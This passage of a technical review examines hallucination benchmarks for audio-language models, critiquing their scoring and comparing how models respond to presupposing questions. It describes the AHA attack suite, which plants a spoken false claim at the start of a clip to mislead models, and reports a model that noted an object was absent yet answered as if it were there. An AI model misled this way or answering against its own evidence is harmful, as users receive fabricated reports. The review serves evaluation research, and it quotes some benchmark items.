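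However, refusals that the scorer classifies as refusals can't explain Gemini's two scores. These count as wrong in both tasks, and the model got 78% of the mismatched questions right, so it refused at most 22% of them. If it refused at the same rate when the sound was present, the scorer must have counted at least 68% of its replies about present sounds as "no". Either the model denied most of the sounds that were present, or it refused far more often when the sound was present, or the scorer counted refusals as denials.

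The last possibility is worth checking because Zhao and colleagues convert replies to yes or no by matching keywords. They have a separate label for refusals such as "I cannot determine". But if the program misses a differently worded refusal and finds "no" inside "not" or "cannot", it would count the reply as a denial. The reply would then be marked wrong if the sound is present and right if it is absent, which would produce Gemini's pattern. This is conjecture, and confirming it would require checking the individual replies.

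Scores far below 50% occur elsewhere in HalluAudio too. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced set, so such low scores suggest refusals, unreadable replies or an unbalanced answer key. Refusals explain some of these scores. Qwen2-Audio scored 0% on the music questions about order and loudness, where Zhao and colleagues report that it often refused to answer. It answered one question about which sound came first by saying it was not sure which was louder.

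Step-Audio 2 mini also scored 0% on loudness in music, though it had no reported tendency to refuse. Seven of the ten models scored exactly 0% or 100% on that task. This could happen if every question had the same right answer and each of these models kept repeating one answer. A perfect score would then be little evidence that the model had listened to the audio.

Some of the published descriptions also conflict with the scores. Zhao and colleagues single out GPT-4o-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni for answering yes to nearly all the music questions about order, yet GPT-4o-Audio scored 99.66% and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 49.38%. Two models that give nearly the same answers to the same questions should get nearly the same score. Scores for individual tasks are therefore best treated as reasons to investigate further, particularly when they are very low or very high.

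### Questions about speakers who are not there

Two tasks in HalluAudio use presupposing questions about the words of a speaker who does not exist. The first has 172 items about what the female says in a clip where no woman speaks, or what the male says where no man speaks. The second has 192 items about what the speaker says in a clip of noise.

Eight of the eleven models scored below 10% both on the questions about a missing man or woman and on noise, and no model did well on both. On the first task, Kimi-Audio scored 82.57% and the next best, Qwen2-Audio, scored 18.97%. On noise, LLaMA-Omni2 scored 99.93% and the next best, Kimi-Audio, scored 8.40%. If noticing that nobody speaks were a general skill, the same models should have led both tasks.

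The replies counted as errors on this task vary widely. For one clip, the correct answer was that no woman was speaking. GPT-4o-Audio said that it couldn't help with identifying specific speakers, which sounds like a privacy rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for the recording, and Qwen2-Audio said it could not answer. None of them made up any words. Zhao and colleagues count all three as false refusals because the recording is enough to establish that no woman speaks. This is a fair judgment of usefulness, but a low score on this task doesn't mean that a model invents speech. Several models did invent whole sentences on the noise clip described earlier.

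LLaMA-Omni2's near-perfect score on noise is puzzling because, in the published example, it responded to a noise clip by saying it had no access to the recording, which Zhao and colleagues list as an error. The automatic scorer may have accepted such refusals as correct because the reference answer is "None". A model that gives the same apology for every clip would then appear to be the only one that never invents speech. The reported score of 99.93% is also impossible with three runs over 192 questions, since 575 correct answers would give 99.8% and 576 would give 100%. The scored set must have differed from the one described.

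### Longer answers in AHa-Bench

AHa-Bench uses a language model instead of keyword matching to sort the replies. It is smaller, with 906 rows in its Hugging Face listing, and Cheng and colleagues, who created it, evaluated seven open models on it. Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and some appear twice with different recordings. For example, the question of whether a human voice is imitating a bassoon appears once with a clip of a person doing so and once with a clip of a real bassoon.

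Sample replies from three models on the AHa-Bench project page show why searching for keywords is not enough. Qwen2-Audio answered some English questions in Chinese. One was about a cat that was not in the recording, and the reply began with the Chinese for "yes", which a search for the English words would miss. When asked whether a cat meows three times, the model replied that the cat meows a total of three times, which means yes but doesn't contain the word. When asked whether a sentence mentions "peace", its reply mentioned a piece of cake.

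Even when replies are read correctly, the answer key can count a reasonable answer as wrong. One question is whether a goat barks three times, and the key's answer is yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the goat does not bark but bleats three times. Its count was right and "bleats" is more accurate than "barks", but its "no" doesn't match the key and is scored as an error. In another clip, a voice calls the Earth a satellite of the Sun, and the question is whether the Earth is a planet according to the audio. The key's answer is no. Gemini replied that the audio doesn't explicitly say, which would most naturally be sorted as unknown and so also fail to match. When Soi and colleagues had people judge samples of answers from this benchmark and from HalluAudio, the people found far fewer hallucinations than the original scorers did.

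Other errors on the page are unrelated to a habit of answering yes. In one clip, a speaker with a childlike voice claims to be very old. Asked whether the speaker is a child, judging by the sound of the voice, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the high pitch but answered no because of what the speaker said. The right answer is yes. In another clip, a narrator describes an audience applauding. Gemini correctly replied that the applause was only described, but GLM-4-Voice answered "yes". A yes-or-no score would make Gemini's mistake about the child look like caution and GLM-4-Voice's mistake about the applause look like a readiness to agree, though both models may have relied on the words instead of the sounds.

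### Why Kimi-Audio's scores differ so much

Sun and colleagues tested models on present and absent sounds in four sets of recordings, including their own SpotSound-Bench. Each clip came with one query that matched a sound in it and one drawn from other clips. TimeAudio, a model trained to locate sounds in time, has no score because it tended to give a time span even for absent sounds, so its replies didn't indicate whether the sound was there. After the training on absent sounds described earlier, Qwen2-Audio improved on SpotSound-Bench from 55.5% to 85.3% for present sounds and from 78.0% to 88.3% for absent ones. Because both rates improved, the model had become more sensitive, with d′ rising from 0.9 to 2.2 (own calculation).

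Kimi-Audio rejected 6.40% of the absent sounds in HalluAudio, 60.5% in SpotSound-Bench and 41.0% in a subset of UnAV-100, a collection of clips from videos. These figures alone don't give a consistent picture of the model. The next table adds its results for present sounds and a result from *AudioMotionBench* (2025), where models judged true and false statements about how a sound source moves. The d′ values were calculated for this report.

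| Test | Present sound or true statement accepted, % | Absent sound or false statement rejected, % | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluAudio | 93.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| UnAV-100 subset | 50.0 | 41.0 | −0.2 |
| SpotSound-Bench | 51.8 | 60.5 | 0.3 |
| AudioGrounding | 54.5 | 60.7 | 0.4 |
| Clotho-Moment | 54.8 | 65.2 | 0.5 |
| AudioMotionBench | 18.9 | 84.4 | 0.1 |

Sensitivity is close to zero in every test. Even an unbiased listener with a d′ of 0.5, the best value in the table, would be only 60% accurate. How often the model answers yes varies from test to test, and when the recording barely affects the answer, almost anything else can affect it. *VocalGrad* (2026) describes similar behaviour in questions about altered voices, where models without reliable acoustic evidence tended to fall back on one answer. For the same kind of clip, MiMo-Audio answered "increase" 90.9% of the time and Gemini 3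 Flash 2.1%.

Several differences between the tests could have moved Kimi-Audio's threshold. HalluAudio uses a direct question, "Does this recording contain…?", while the prompt that Sun and colleagues published for their own model describes the task as identifying whether the sound in a query occurs. If the other models received that prompt too, it may have encouraged "yes" answers less than HalluAudio's question did. The recordings also differ. Clips in SpotSound-Bench last 54 seconds on average, and the target sound lasts only about four. Zhao and colleagues list the model as Kimi-Audio-7B but do not state whether they used the version trained to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they scored replies that were neither yes nor no. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time for this model, so it is unclear which matters most.

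Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. Sun and colleagues list 997 queries for the UnAV-100 subset and 100 for AudioGrounding, but the two numbers seem to be swapped, because the percentages for UnAV-100 are all whole numbers, as 100 queries would give, and those for AudioGrounding are not. With 100 queries, 41.0% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the slightly negative d′ is compatible with zero, but the gap between 41% and 6.4% is too large to be due to chance.

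A shifting threshold doesn't fully explain Audio Flamingo 3's results. On SpotSound-Bench it accepted 85.5% of the present sounds and rejected 95.0% of the absent ones, a d′ of 2.7. In HalluAudio its d′ was 0.4, mostly because it got only 27% of the presence questions right. When Lee and colleagues told it to answer only yes or no, it accepted between 76% and 94% of the present sounds, depending on the wording. The low HalluAudio score may therefore come from replies that the scorer parsed incorrectly. But Khalooei and Sabokrou gave the same instruction and the model accepted only about a fifth of the present sounds, so it may also be unusually unlikely to say yes to some kinds of clips.

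## Questions that take the absent sound for granted

A question such as "How many times does a cow moo in the recording?" presupposes that the sound is present, whereas a yes-or-no question indicates that it may be missing. Soi and colleagues include presupposing questions, such as one about the number of cat meows in a clip of a doorbell. Seth and colleagues built their AHA attack suite around comparing the two kinds of question.

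### How the AHA attack suite works

The clips come from AudioCaps and Clotho, two collections of everyday sounds, and from MusicCaps, a music collection. The caption filter described earlier keeps a clip if its captions agree on the types of sound source, their approximate number and the setting. Gemini 3 Pro then lists the sounds in the captions and proposes four others, two plausible in the scene and two random. Seth and colleagues call the plausible ones adversarial, but Gemini chooses them by judgment, whereas POPE counts which items occur together.

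Each absent sound gets a direct question, such as "Is a dog barking present in the audio?", and one that assumes the sound is there and asks how, when, where or why, such as "Why is the police siren wailing in the background?" This makes eight typed questions per clip.

A second form of the attack puts the false premise in the recording. Gemini writes a remark such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance", and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud at the start of the clip. The paper reports 6,500 question-answer pairs in the whole suite, while the project page lists 6,600. If every clip has all its typed and spoken variants, the suite contains only about 400 clips.

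Another language model, GPT-5.2, uses a reference description to judge whether each answer treats the absent sound as real. The attack success rate is the share of answers that do. In a check of 200 answers, people agreed with GPT-5.2 92.4% of the time. Since 92.4% of 200 isn't a whole number, the figure may be an average over several raters. The 7.6% disagreement rate matters little for a difference of 50 points, but it is larger than the lowest attack success rate in the results, Audio Flamingo 3's 1.90% for direct questions about random sounds.

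Some answers are also hard to classify. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images in *PVFH-Bench* and had a second judge mark the answers again. Under the second judge, Seed-2.0-Lite's accuracy on the hardest presupposing questions fell from 69% to 54%. The model often denied that the object was there but then gave a position for it or for something similar, and the second judge was stricter about such answers.

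### Results for typed questions

The table gives attack success rates in percent for the typed questions, with no added voice.

| Model | Random, direct | Random, presupposing | Plausible, direct | Plausible, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.68 | 79.97 | 80.14 | 77.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.58 | 68.74 | 28.32 | 79.19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.63 | 76.25 | 21.35 | 85.99 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.90 | 87.05 | 15.63 | 89.03 |
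| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.88 | 59.67 | 22.02 | 71.07 |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.35 | 84.37 | 64.34 | 90.67 |

With random sounds, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rises from 10.88% when asked directly to 59.67% when the question presupposes the sound, and Audio Flamingo 3's rises from 1.90% to 87.05%. If both questions cover the same sounds, as the design implies, then for at least 85% of the random sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the sound only when the question assumed it. For Gemini 3 Pro the minimum is 49%, or about four fifths of its errors on such questions (own calculations).

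Seth and colleagues write that presupposing questions raise the rate at which every model accepts absent sounds. For typed questions, the exception is R1-AQA, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about audio. Its rate for plausible sounds falls slightly, from 80.14% to 77.63%. It accepts most absent sounds however the question is worded, so there is little room for an increase. Seth and colleagues also write that every model accepts plausible absent sounds more often than random ones, even with direct questions, but Qwen3-Omni accepted slightly fewer of the plausible ones.

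The abstract gives Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate as 95.35%, but that number is not in the results table, where the model's highest rate is 99.19%. The table is the better source because it covers every condition and is the same in the paper and on the project page.

The rates for plausible sounds probably count some correct answers as hallucinations. One question on the project page is what the drum machine sounds like in a dancehall track. The reference description mentions a singer and a keyboard and marks the drum machine as absent. Dancehall usually has programmed drums, so Gemini 3 Pro may well have been right when it described an electronic, syncopated rhythm. Another item marks the hi-hat as absent from a hip-hop track with snare, kick and crash cymbal, which is also doubtful. This objection applies much less to random sounds, such as beeping in a nature recording, and they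 show the same large increase.

The suite asks only about absent sounds, so a model that rejected every premise would score a perfect 0% but be useless to someone asking about a real siren.

### Hearing, checking or politeness

A model could describe seagulls that aren't in the recording because it has too little information to tell that they are absent. It could also have that information but not use it when answering, or detect that the seagulls are absent and still answer as if they were there because the user assumed so.

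The first explanation is unlikely to be complete, because the results differ between direct and presupposing questions even though the recording is the same. To rule out a simple tendency to answer no, Seth and colleagues would need to ask the same direct question about a version of the clip with seagulls added, as Kuan and Lee did with barks and coughs.

Text models also accept false premises. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*) asked them about the positions of German political parties. Direct questions asked whether a party held a position, while loaded questions assumed the opposite of the truth, for example by asking whether voters had discovered it. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its answers. Even when it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts for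 only about 53% of the loaded questions.

*PVFH-Bench* makes the same comparison for images. Its 258 pictures each contain an object, such as a newspaper, that resembles an absent one, such as a magazine. Ten models correctly said no 78% of the time on average when asked directly whether the absent object was there, but rejected the premise only 44% of the time when asked where it was. For models that reasoned step by step before answering, more than two thirds of the errors on the second question involved objects that the same model had said were absent when asked directly.

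The written reasoning in two of these cases suggests different causes. Asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it was confident there was no license plate, "But I have to answer the question", and picked a side. It had checked for the plate and seen that it was absent, but answered anyway. In the other case, the model described a newspaper as "a newspaper or a large magazine" and then located the magazine. A language model that sorted the failures classified more of them under this second pattern. A question about seagulls might similarly lead an audio model to treat a squeak in the surf as a gull, and the question's wording would then have changed how the model interpreted the sound.

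Politeness is harder to establish as a cause. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may copy the human habit of avoiding contradiction. They point out that GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was to agree, but only 63.6% when it was to disagree. A general tendency to say yes would produce the same difference.

A better test compares how readily models give way to a hidden assumption and to open pressure. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of misleading models on audio questions that the models had answered correctly. One was to assume a wrong answer in the instruction, as in "Analyze the provided audio about [wrong answer]." On two sets of general audio questions, this changed between 40% and 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Telling the model outright that a different answer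 was right changed only about 9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers and 13–14% of Audio Flamingo 3's, though Qwen2-Audio gave way to both methods.

If the models were mainly avoiding offence, open disagreement should have changed more of their answers than a passing phrase did. The comparison is imperfect because, with open disagreement, the model's earlier answer was also in the conversation, which may have made it less likely to change that answer. The passing phrase also looks like information from somebody who knows the recording. But the same phrase changed only 2% of Gemini's correct answers to spoken arithmetic problems, so Gemini doesn't accept every premise. It seems to accept them more often when its own evidence is weak.

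Training could explain why models accept questions about absent sounds, without assuming that they are being polite. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), a study of image models, notes that if every training question concerns an object that is in the picture, the model learns to accept whatever a question assumes. In its examples, models trained this way invented details of absent objects, while a model trained on descriptions rejected the question. In terms of the language prior, such training makes a model more likely to answer a question about distance with a distance.

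People are suggestible too. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a short film and then asked some of them about things that were not in it. A week later, students who had been asked presupposing questions, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", reported seeing 29.2% of the absent items, compared with 15.6% for students asked direct questions and 8.4% for those asked neither. Loftus measured later memory rather than the immediate answer, so the closest test for an audio model would be to ask the presupposing question first and the direct one afterwards, in the same conversation.

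### Controls that could separate the causes

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) includes two helpful controls for questions that a spoken passage does not answer. One gives a text model a transcript of the passage, which makes it easier to separate listening from reasoning. The other adds an instruction that allows the model to say that the audio doesn't provide the information.

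With a synthetic voice, the text model answered every question about stated facts correctly, but it also answered 62.5% of the unanswerable questions. The instruction reduced that to 2.5%, while the model wrongly refused 6.7% of the answerable questions. The model could therefore use the information it had to recognize unanswerable questions, but it often answered them without the instruction. Qwen2-Audio, working from the recording, answered 92.5% of the unanswerable questions without the instruction and 17.5% with it. However, it also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions, so much of the improvement came from refusing questions indiscriminately.

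The results changed with human voices and harder questions, which people had written to look answerable. Even with the instruction, the text model answered 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8%. In a smaller comparison with identical questions, replacing the synthetic voice with a human one raised the share the text model answered from 11.1% to 65.9%, largely because the transcripts got worse. A control for hearing can therefore fail if the transcript contains errors.

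For the seagull clip, a complete written list of the sounds serves the same purpose as a perfect transcript. If a model reads that the clip contains only ocean waves and still says how far away the seagulls are, poor hearing can't be the reason. The second control tells the model it may reject the premise, but this doesn't isolate politeness because it also reminds the model to check. Attributing the assumption to an unreliable automatic log instead would let the model reject it without contradicting anyone in the conversation. If the model then rejects the assumption much more often, politeness becomes a more likely cause of the error.

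Each version also needs questions about sounds that are present, to catch models that start rejecting everything. Multiple-choice tests make refusal even easier. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) includes questions that do not fit the recording, but Nesterenko and colleagues point out that a "none of the above" option is itself a hint. Seth and colleagues' follow-ups on attention, step-by-step prompting and retraining don't include these controls.

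### When a voice in the recording mentions the sound

The next table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for clips that begin with the synthetic voice. The paper's "explicit" question asks the model to describe everything it hears, and the "implicit" one presupposes the absent sound; neither is a yes-or-no question.

| Model | Random, description | Random, presupposing | Plausible, description | Plausible, presupposing |
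|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 10.52 | 96.49 | 10.47 | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.87 | 59.59 | 94.57 | 96.71 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.69 | 91.71 | 47.87 | 95.72 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.50 | 98.66 | 58.24 | 99.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.19 | 67.01 | 38.82 | 79.65 |
| GPT 4 Audio | 74.43 | 64.74 | 96.32 | 95.93 |

Seth and colleagues conclude that planted speech is much more effective than typed questions, citing Audio Flamingo 3's rise from 1.90% to 53.40% for random sounds and from 15.63% to 67.05% for plausible ones. Their table gives the two higher figures as 58.50% and 58.24%, which would mean that plausibility made almost no difference. Whichever figures are correct, the test also changed from a yes-or-no question to a request for a description, so the voice may not explain the whole effect. R1-AQA's figure for random sounds fell from 71.68% to 10.52%, perhaps because a description can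 leave the sound out.

The presupposing questions allow a fairer comparison. Adding the voice raised the rate by 5 to 18 points in ten of twelve cases. The rate fell in the other two, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT 4 Audio with random sounds. In that setting, both models also did worse on descriptions than on presupposing questions, contrary to the general claim that models do worse on the latter. GPT 4 Audio also did slightly worse on descriptions with plausible sounds.

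The labels of the two question types are uncertain. Six of the thirteen sample items on the project page have a label that conflicts with the paper's definition. "What sounds are present throughout this audio?" is labeled implicit in one example and explicit in another. If the full suite has the same problem, the difference between the description and presupposing columns means little.

In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) test spoken claims with better controls. They pair environmental recordings with a synthetic voice that makes a true or false claim about them, and for most tasks they also test the recording without speech. They count how often a wrong answer is the one the voice suggested. Across five models, accuracy at identifying the sound was 24.8 to 46.5 points lower with false claims than with true ones. This gap overstates the harm from false claims, since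 true claims give the answer away, but the models often identified the sound well without any speech.

The voice can mislead a model without drowning out the sound. Wang, Li and Yoshino asked models about the order of two sounds and played the voice only after both had ended, but the models still made many errors. Telling the models to rely on the environmental sounds sometimes restored accuracy. In other cases, they followed the voice less often but chose another wrong answer. *DEAF* (2026) distinguished misleading speech in the recording from a misleading typed prompt, and found that most models did worst when given both.

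### Is repeating the voice a hallucination?

The planted voice is part of the recording, and what it says is some evidence about which sounds are present. A person who hears somebody say "I can hear rain" over a noisy engine has some reason to think it is raining. The model may also mistake the voice for the user's, since people speak to voice assistants through the same channel. Yao and colleagues found that on spoken arithmetic and moral questions, misleading remarks changed 18.5% of correct answers on average when typed and 41.5% when spoken.

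The answer "The woman says she hears rain" is accurate. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) makes a similar distinction for images, where mentioning a dog on a sign doesn't assert that a dog is there. The answer "It is raining" is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues' definition would count it as a hallucination because no acoustic evidence supports it, while Soi and colleagues' broader "relevant evidence" could arguably include the woman's remark.

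Several sample answers seem to give the time when a sound is named instead of when it occurs. Audio Flamingo 3 placed a toilet flush between 1.7 and 2.7 seconds, and Qwen3-Omni placed a siren in the first second. These answers are wrong, but the voice speaks at the start of these clips, so they may be based on the spoken words rather than made up entirely.

Gemini 3 Pro went further with a clip of bells, a train whistle and a crowd. It quoted the woman's remark about a piano, then reported a short piano phrase right after it and another several seconds later. Nothing she said supports those details, so this is a hallucination under any of the definitions. The attack success rate counts this response the same as one that only repeats her claim. Asking which sounds are audible, regardless of what the speaker mentions, would remove much of the ambiguity, especially if the test also included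 clips where the speaker is right.

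## Free descriptions and open answers, checked claim by claim

When testers give a prompt such as "Describe the audio", they don't name a sound for the model to confirm or deny. The answer can contain any claim, so testers have to identify the claims in it before checking them.

### Counting nouns in captions

Kuan and colleagues (2024) asked models to caption AudioCaps clips as well as answer yes-or-no questions. They scored the captions with ECHO (Evaluation of Caption Hallucination in audiO), which they modelled on a measure of invented objects in image captions. *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning With Faithful Guidance Using Audio-text Shared Latent Representation* (2023) had already proposed a hallucination measure for audio captions.

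To calculate ECHO, a program extracts the nouns from a model's caption and treats each one as a sound source that the model reports. It compares them with a reference list, which combines the clip's labels with the nouns in its human captions. ECHO has an object-level version and a sentence-level version, and a companion score called Cover measures how much the model mentioned:

object-level ECHO = objects in the caption that are not on the list / all objects in the caption

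sentence-level ECHO = captions with at least one unlisted object / all captions

Cover = listed objects that the caption mentions / all listed objects

Suppose a clip contains a barking dog, a passing motorcycle and faint birdsong. Its labels are "dog" and "motorcycle", and a person has captioned it "A puppy yaps as a motorcycle drives past." The reference list is then dog, motorcycle and puppy. A model writes "A dog barks, a motorbike passes, birds sing and rain falls."

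Only one of the model's four nouns, "dog", is on the list, so word-for-word matching gives an object-level ECHO of 75% and a Cover of 33%. Treating "motorbike" and "motorcycle" as the same thing lowers ECHO to 50%, and adding the birds to the list lowers it to 25%. This last figure is correct, because a listener would object only to the rain. Cover rises to 100% once the synonyms are merged. The sentence-level score counts the caption as hallucinated with or without these corrections, because the rain is invented.

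A better matching program can resolve the motorbike case, but the bird case requires better information about the recording. Kuan and colleagues acknowledge that extracted nouns may not match the annotators' words, so they also had GPT-4 compare each caption with the labels and human captions. For Qwen-Audio-Chat with sampled decoding, the object-level rate fell from 39.5% to 25.7%. For LTU-AS it fell only from 85.2% to 84.1%, so GPT-4 was not simply accepting every mismatch.

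The change in scoring also changed the ranking. With noun matching, SALMONN-13B had a rate of 43.6%, ten points worse than the specialised captioning model. With GPT-4 scoring, its rate was 22.7%, slightly better than the specialised model's 26.2%. With either method, no model's Cover reached 20%, so the captions left out most of the listed objects.

GPT-4 received only text, so it could not tell whether the birds were there. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) describes the same problem for detailed descriptions of audio and video. Its test detects errors in details that the reference mentions, but it can't reliably detect unrelated fabrications, because a detail missing from the reference may still be in the clip.

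Sentence-level rates also depend on how much a model writes. If each sound it mentions has a 10% chance of being invented, independently of the others, then 27% of captions that mention three sounds will contain at least one invented sound, as will 65% of captions that mention ten.

### How MISHAP-Bench asks and judges

An answer's nouns carry only some of its claims. "A piano plays a sad phrase twice" also makes claims about mood and number, which ECHO ignores. A language model can check such claims against a written description of the clip. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), for example, the judge model decides whether the clip's metadata supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it.

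Soi and colleagues used such a judge in MISHAP-Bench, released in September 2026. It has 3,000 clips, split equally among music, environmental sound and speech, with four open questions per clip. A model wrote the questions from each clip and its description, and each question is meant to draw out an unsupported answer. Half are context questions, about the audio, and half are knowledge questions, about related facts.

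The context questions use three strategies:

- **Contradicted premise:** the question changes something about a real sound. One asks how many drum-kit hits are audible when the percussive sounds come from a guitar.
- **Absent premise:** the question assumes a sound that is not there, such as a cat in a clip of a doorbell.
- **False negation:** the question denies something that is there, for example by claiming that a speaker never names William when he does.

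The knowledge questions use four:

- **Niche specifics:** the question asks for an obscure fact, such as the exact date of the atomic strike after Hiroshima.
- **Unknowable provenance:** the question asks for something no recording could reveal, such as who recorded a glass shattering and with which microphone.
- **False authority:** the question cites an invented source, such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas".
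- **False premise:** the question states a falsehood about the world, such as that Alberta is a US state.

Each question has its own rubric, which a language model drafted in the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, receives the question, the answer, the description of the clip, the rubric and six worked examples. For knowledge questions it can also run up to three web searches. It gives one verdict per answer, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers it labels hallucinated.

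Some of the judge's rules are strict. For example, a reply that the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" does not cover a certain drum stroke counts as a hallucination because it treats the atlas as real. The rules for knowledge questions are more lenient about mishearing the clip, which the judge is told to treat as an error of perception. A model could therefore mention rain in a clip without any and still get a grounded verdict if the question was about the microphone, so only the context questions measure hallucinated sounds.

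### Results by type of question

The table gives hallucination rates in percent for seven of the ten models that Soi and colleagues tested.

| Model | Contradicted premise | Absent premise | False negation | Niche specifics | Unknowable provenance | False authority | False premise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.3 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 26.9 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 54.6 | 36.1 |
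| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.9 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 36.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60.5 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 35.8 | 48.9 | 28.2 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 64.3 | 51.7 | 45.2 | 39.7 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.8 | 70.1 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 93.9 | 78.4 | 64.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 85.0 | 90.9 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 95.2 | 82.8 | 74.8 |

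The overall hallucination rate is a poor guide to how often a model reports absent sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have similar overall rates, at 36.1% and 36.5%, but on questions that assume something absent from the clip, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated in 49.6% of its answers and Gemini in 34.8%. The published rates imply that about 59% of the context questions contradict something in the clip, 22% deny something and only 19% assume something absent, which is roughly 9% of the whole benchmark (own calculation).

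Among the context questions, nine of the ten models did best on false negation. A model only has to hear the name "William" once to refute the claim that nobody says it, while absence is harder to establish, as explained earlier. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which rejected claims of absent sounds more often than false denials. It did worst on contradicted premises, where the question misdescribes a sound that is present.

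In both the absent-premise test in MISHAP-Bench and the attack suite of Seth and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the fewest false premises, Qwen3-Omni accepted more and Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the most, although the clips, questions and judges differed. The rates were lower in MISHAP-Bench, where Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 49.6% of false premises. In the attack suite, it accepted 69% of random sounds and 79% of plausible ones when typed questions presupposed them.

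### Why music is worst and speech best

All ten models had their highest overall rate on music and their lowest on speech. The next table shows separate rates, in percent, for context questions and knowledge questions for four of these models.

| Model | Music, context | Music, knowledge | Sound, context | Sound, knowledge | Speech, context | Speech, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.6 | 35.2 | 62.6 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 |
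| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.8 | 38.5 | 50.6 | 15.2 | 37.2 | 18.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.5 | 62.3 | 71.8 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| MiMo-Audio | 87.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 60.2 | 63.9 | 68.3 |

Soi and colleagues suggest that speech gives a model words to check a premise against, while music and environmental sound have to be interpreted. Gemini's results fit this well, with a rate on context questions of 9.5% for speech and 73.6% for music. The advantage of speech mostly disappears on knowledge questions, where a transcript rarely contains the answer. Nine of the ten models did worse on knowledge questions about speech than on those about environmental sound.

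The judge also has better evidence for speech. A transcript records nearly every word, so the judge can tell whether a speaker mentioned William. Music clips come with a short caption or, for the drum recordings, only the type of stroke and the tonic. If a model correctly describes something else in the music, the judge can't confirm it. This could widen the gap between music and speech on context questions, but it can't explain the whole gap. Most models also did much worse on knowledge questions about music than about speech, and for those questions the judge doesn't rely on the description for facts about the world. Every model also accepted false premises most often in music.

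Free captions show a similar pattern. In *AudioCapBench*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare captions from 13 commercial models with reference captions. Eleven models scored worst on music and ten scored best on speech, although the researchers write that all 13 did both. The overall scores combine accuracy, completeness and freedom from invention, so they do not show that models invent more in music.

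### Answers that decline

When a question asks about provenance that can't be known, such as who made a recording, the right answer is "I can't tell." A model that always gave this answer would score 0%, the best possible score, and Qwen2.5-Omni came close at 1.4%. But the judge also counts a refusal as grounded when an answer exists, so a model isn't penalized for declining to give the date of the second atomic strike, which is well documented.

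Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on roughly three quarters of the knowledge questions about sound and speech, and its hallucination rates were 15.2% for sound and 18.1% for speech. If no abstentions counted as hallucinations, it hallucinated on about 60% of the sound questions it answered and about 70% of the speech questions it answered (own calculation). A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers, even if it is usually wrong when it does.

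Leaving things out of a caption has the same effect as declining to answer. Qiu and colleagues rate captions for freedom from invention on a scale of 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The model gpt-4o-mini-audio-preview scored highest, at 7.90, but lowest for accuracy (1.63) and completeness (1.41). Its captions were short and generic, so they contained little to get wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.42 for freedom from invention, but 6.18 for accuracy and 6.39 for completeness.

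Neither result shows that the cautious model processes audio better. A test of that would mix questions with known answers among the unanswerable ones, then report the share of answerable questions each model answered correctly and the share of its answers, not counting refusals, that were hallucinated. Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate keeps a model from lowering it just by declining more often, and the share answered correctly falls when a model declines questions it could have answered.

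### Why earlier scorers found more hallucination

Soi and colleagues also tested whether older benchmarks measure the same thing. They took 1,000 answers each from AHa-Bench (Cheng and colleagues) and HalluAudio (Zhao and colleagues), spread about evenly over eight open models. They scored each set with the benchmark's original method, with human annotators and with their own judge. On both benchmarks, the original methods found far more hallucination than the annotators did, while the results from their own judge were close to the annotators'.

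The original scorers compare each answer with a key and count every mismatch as an error. Soi and colleagues name three kinds of reply that lose points this way without inventing anything: admissions of uncertainty, corrections of misleading questions, and answers that are incomplete but supported.

Matching against an answer key can also miss hallucinations. If the right answer is yes and a model replies "Yes, a dog barks twice near a waterfall", the reply is marked correct even though the waterfall is made up. In these samples, false alarms clearly outnumbered such misses, probably because yes-or-no questions tend to get short replies with few extra claims.

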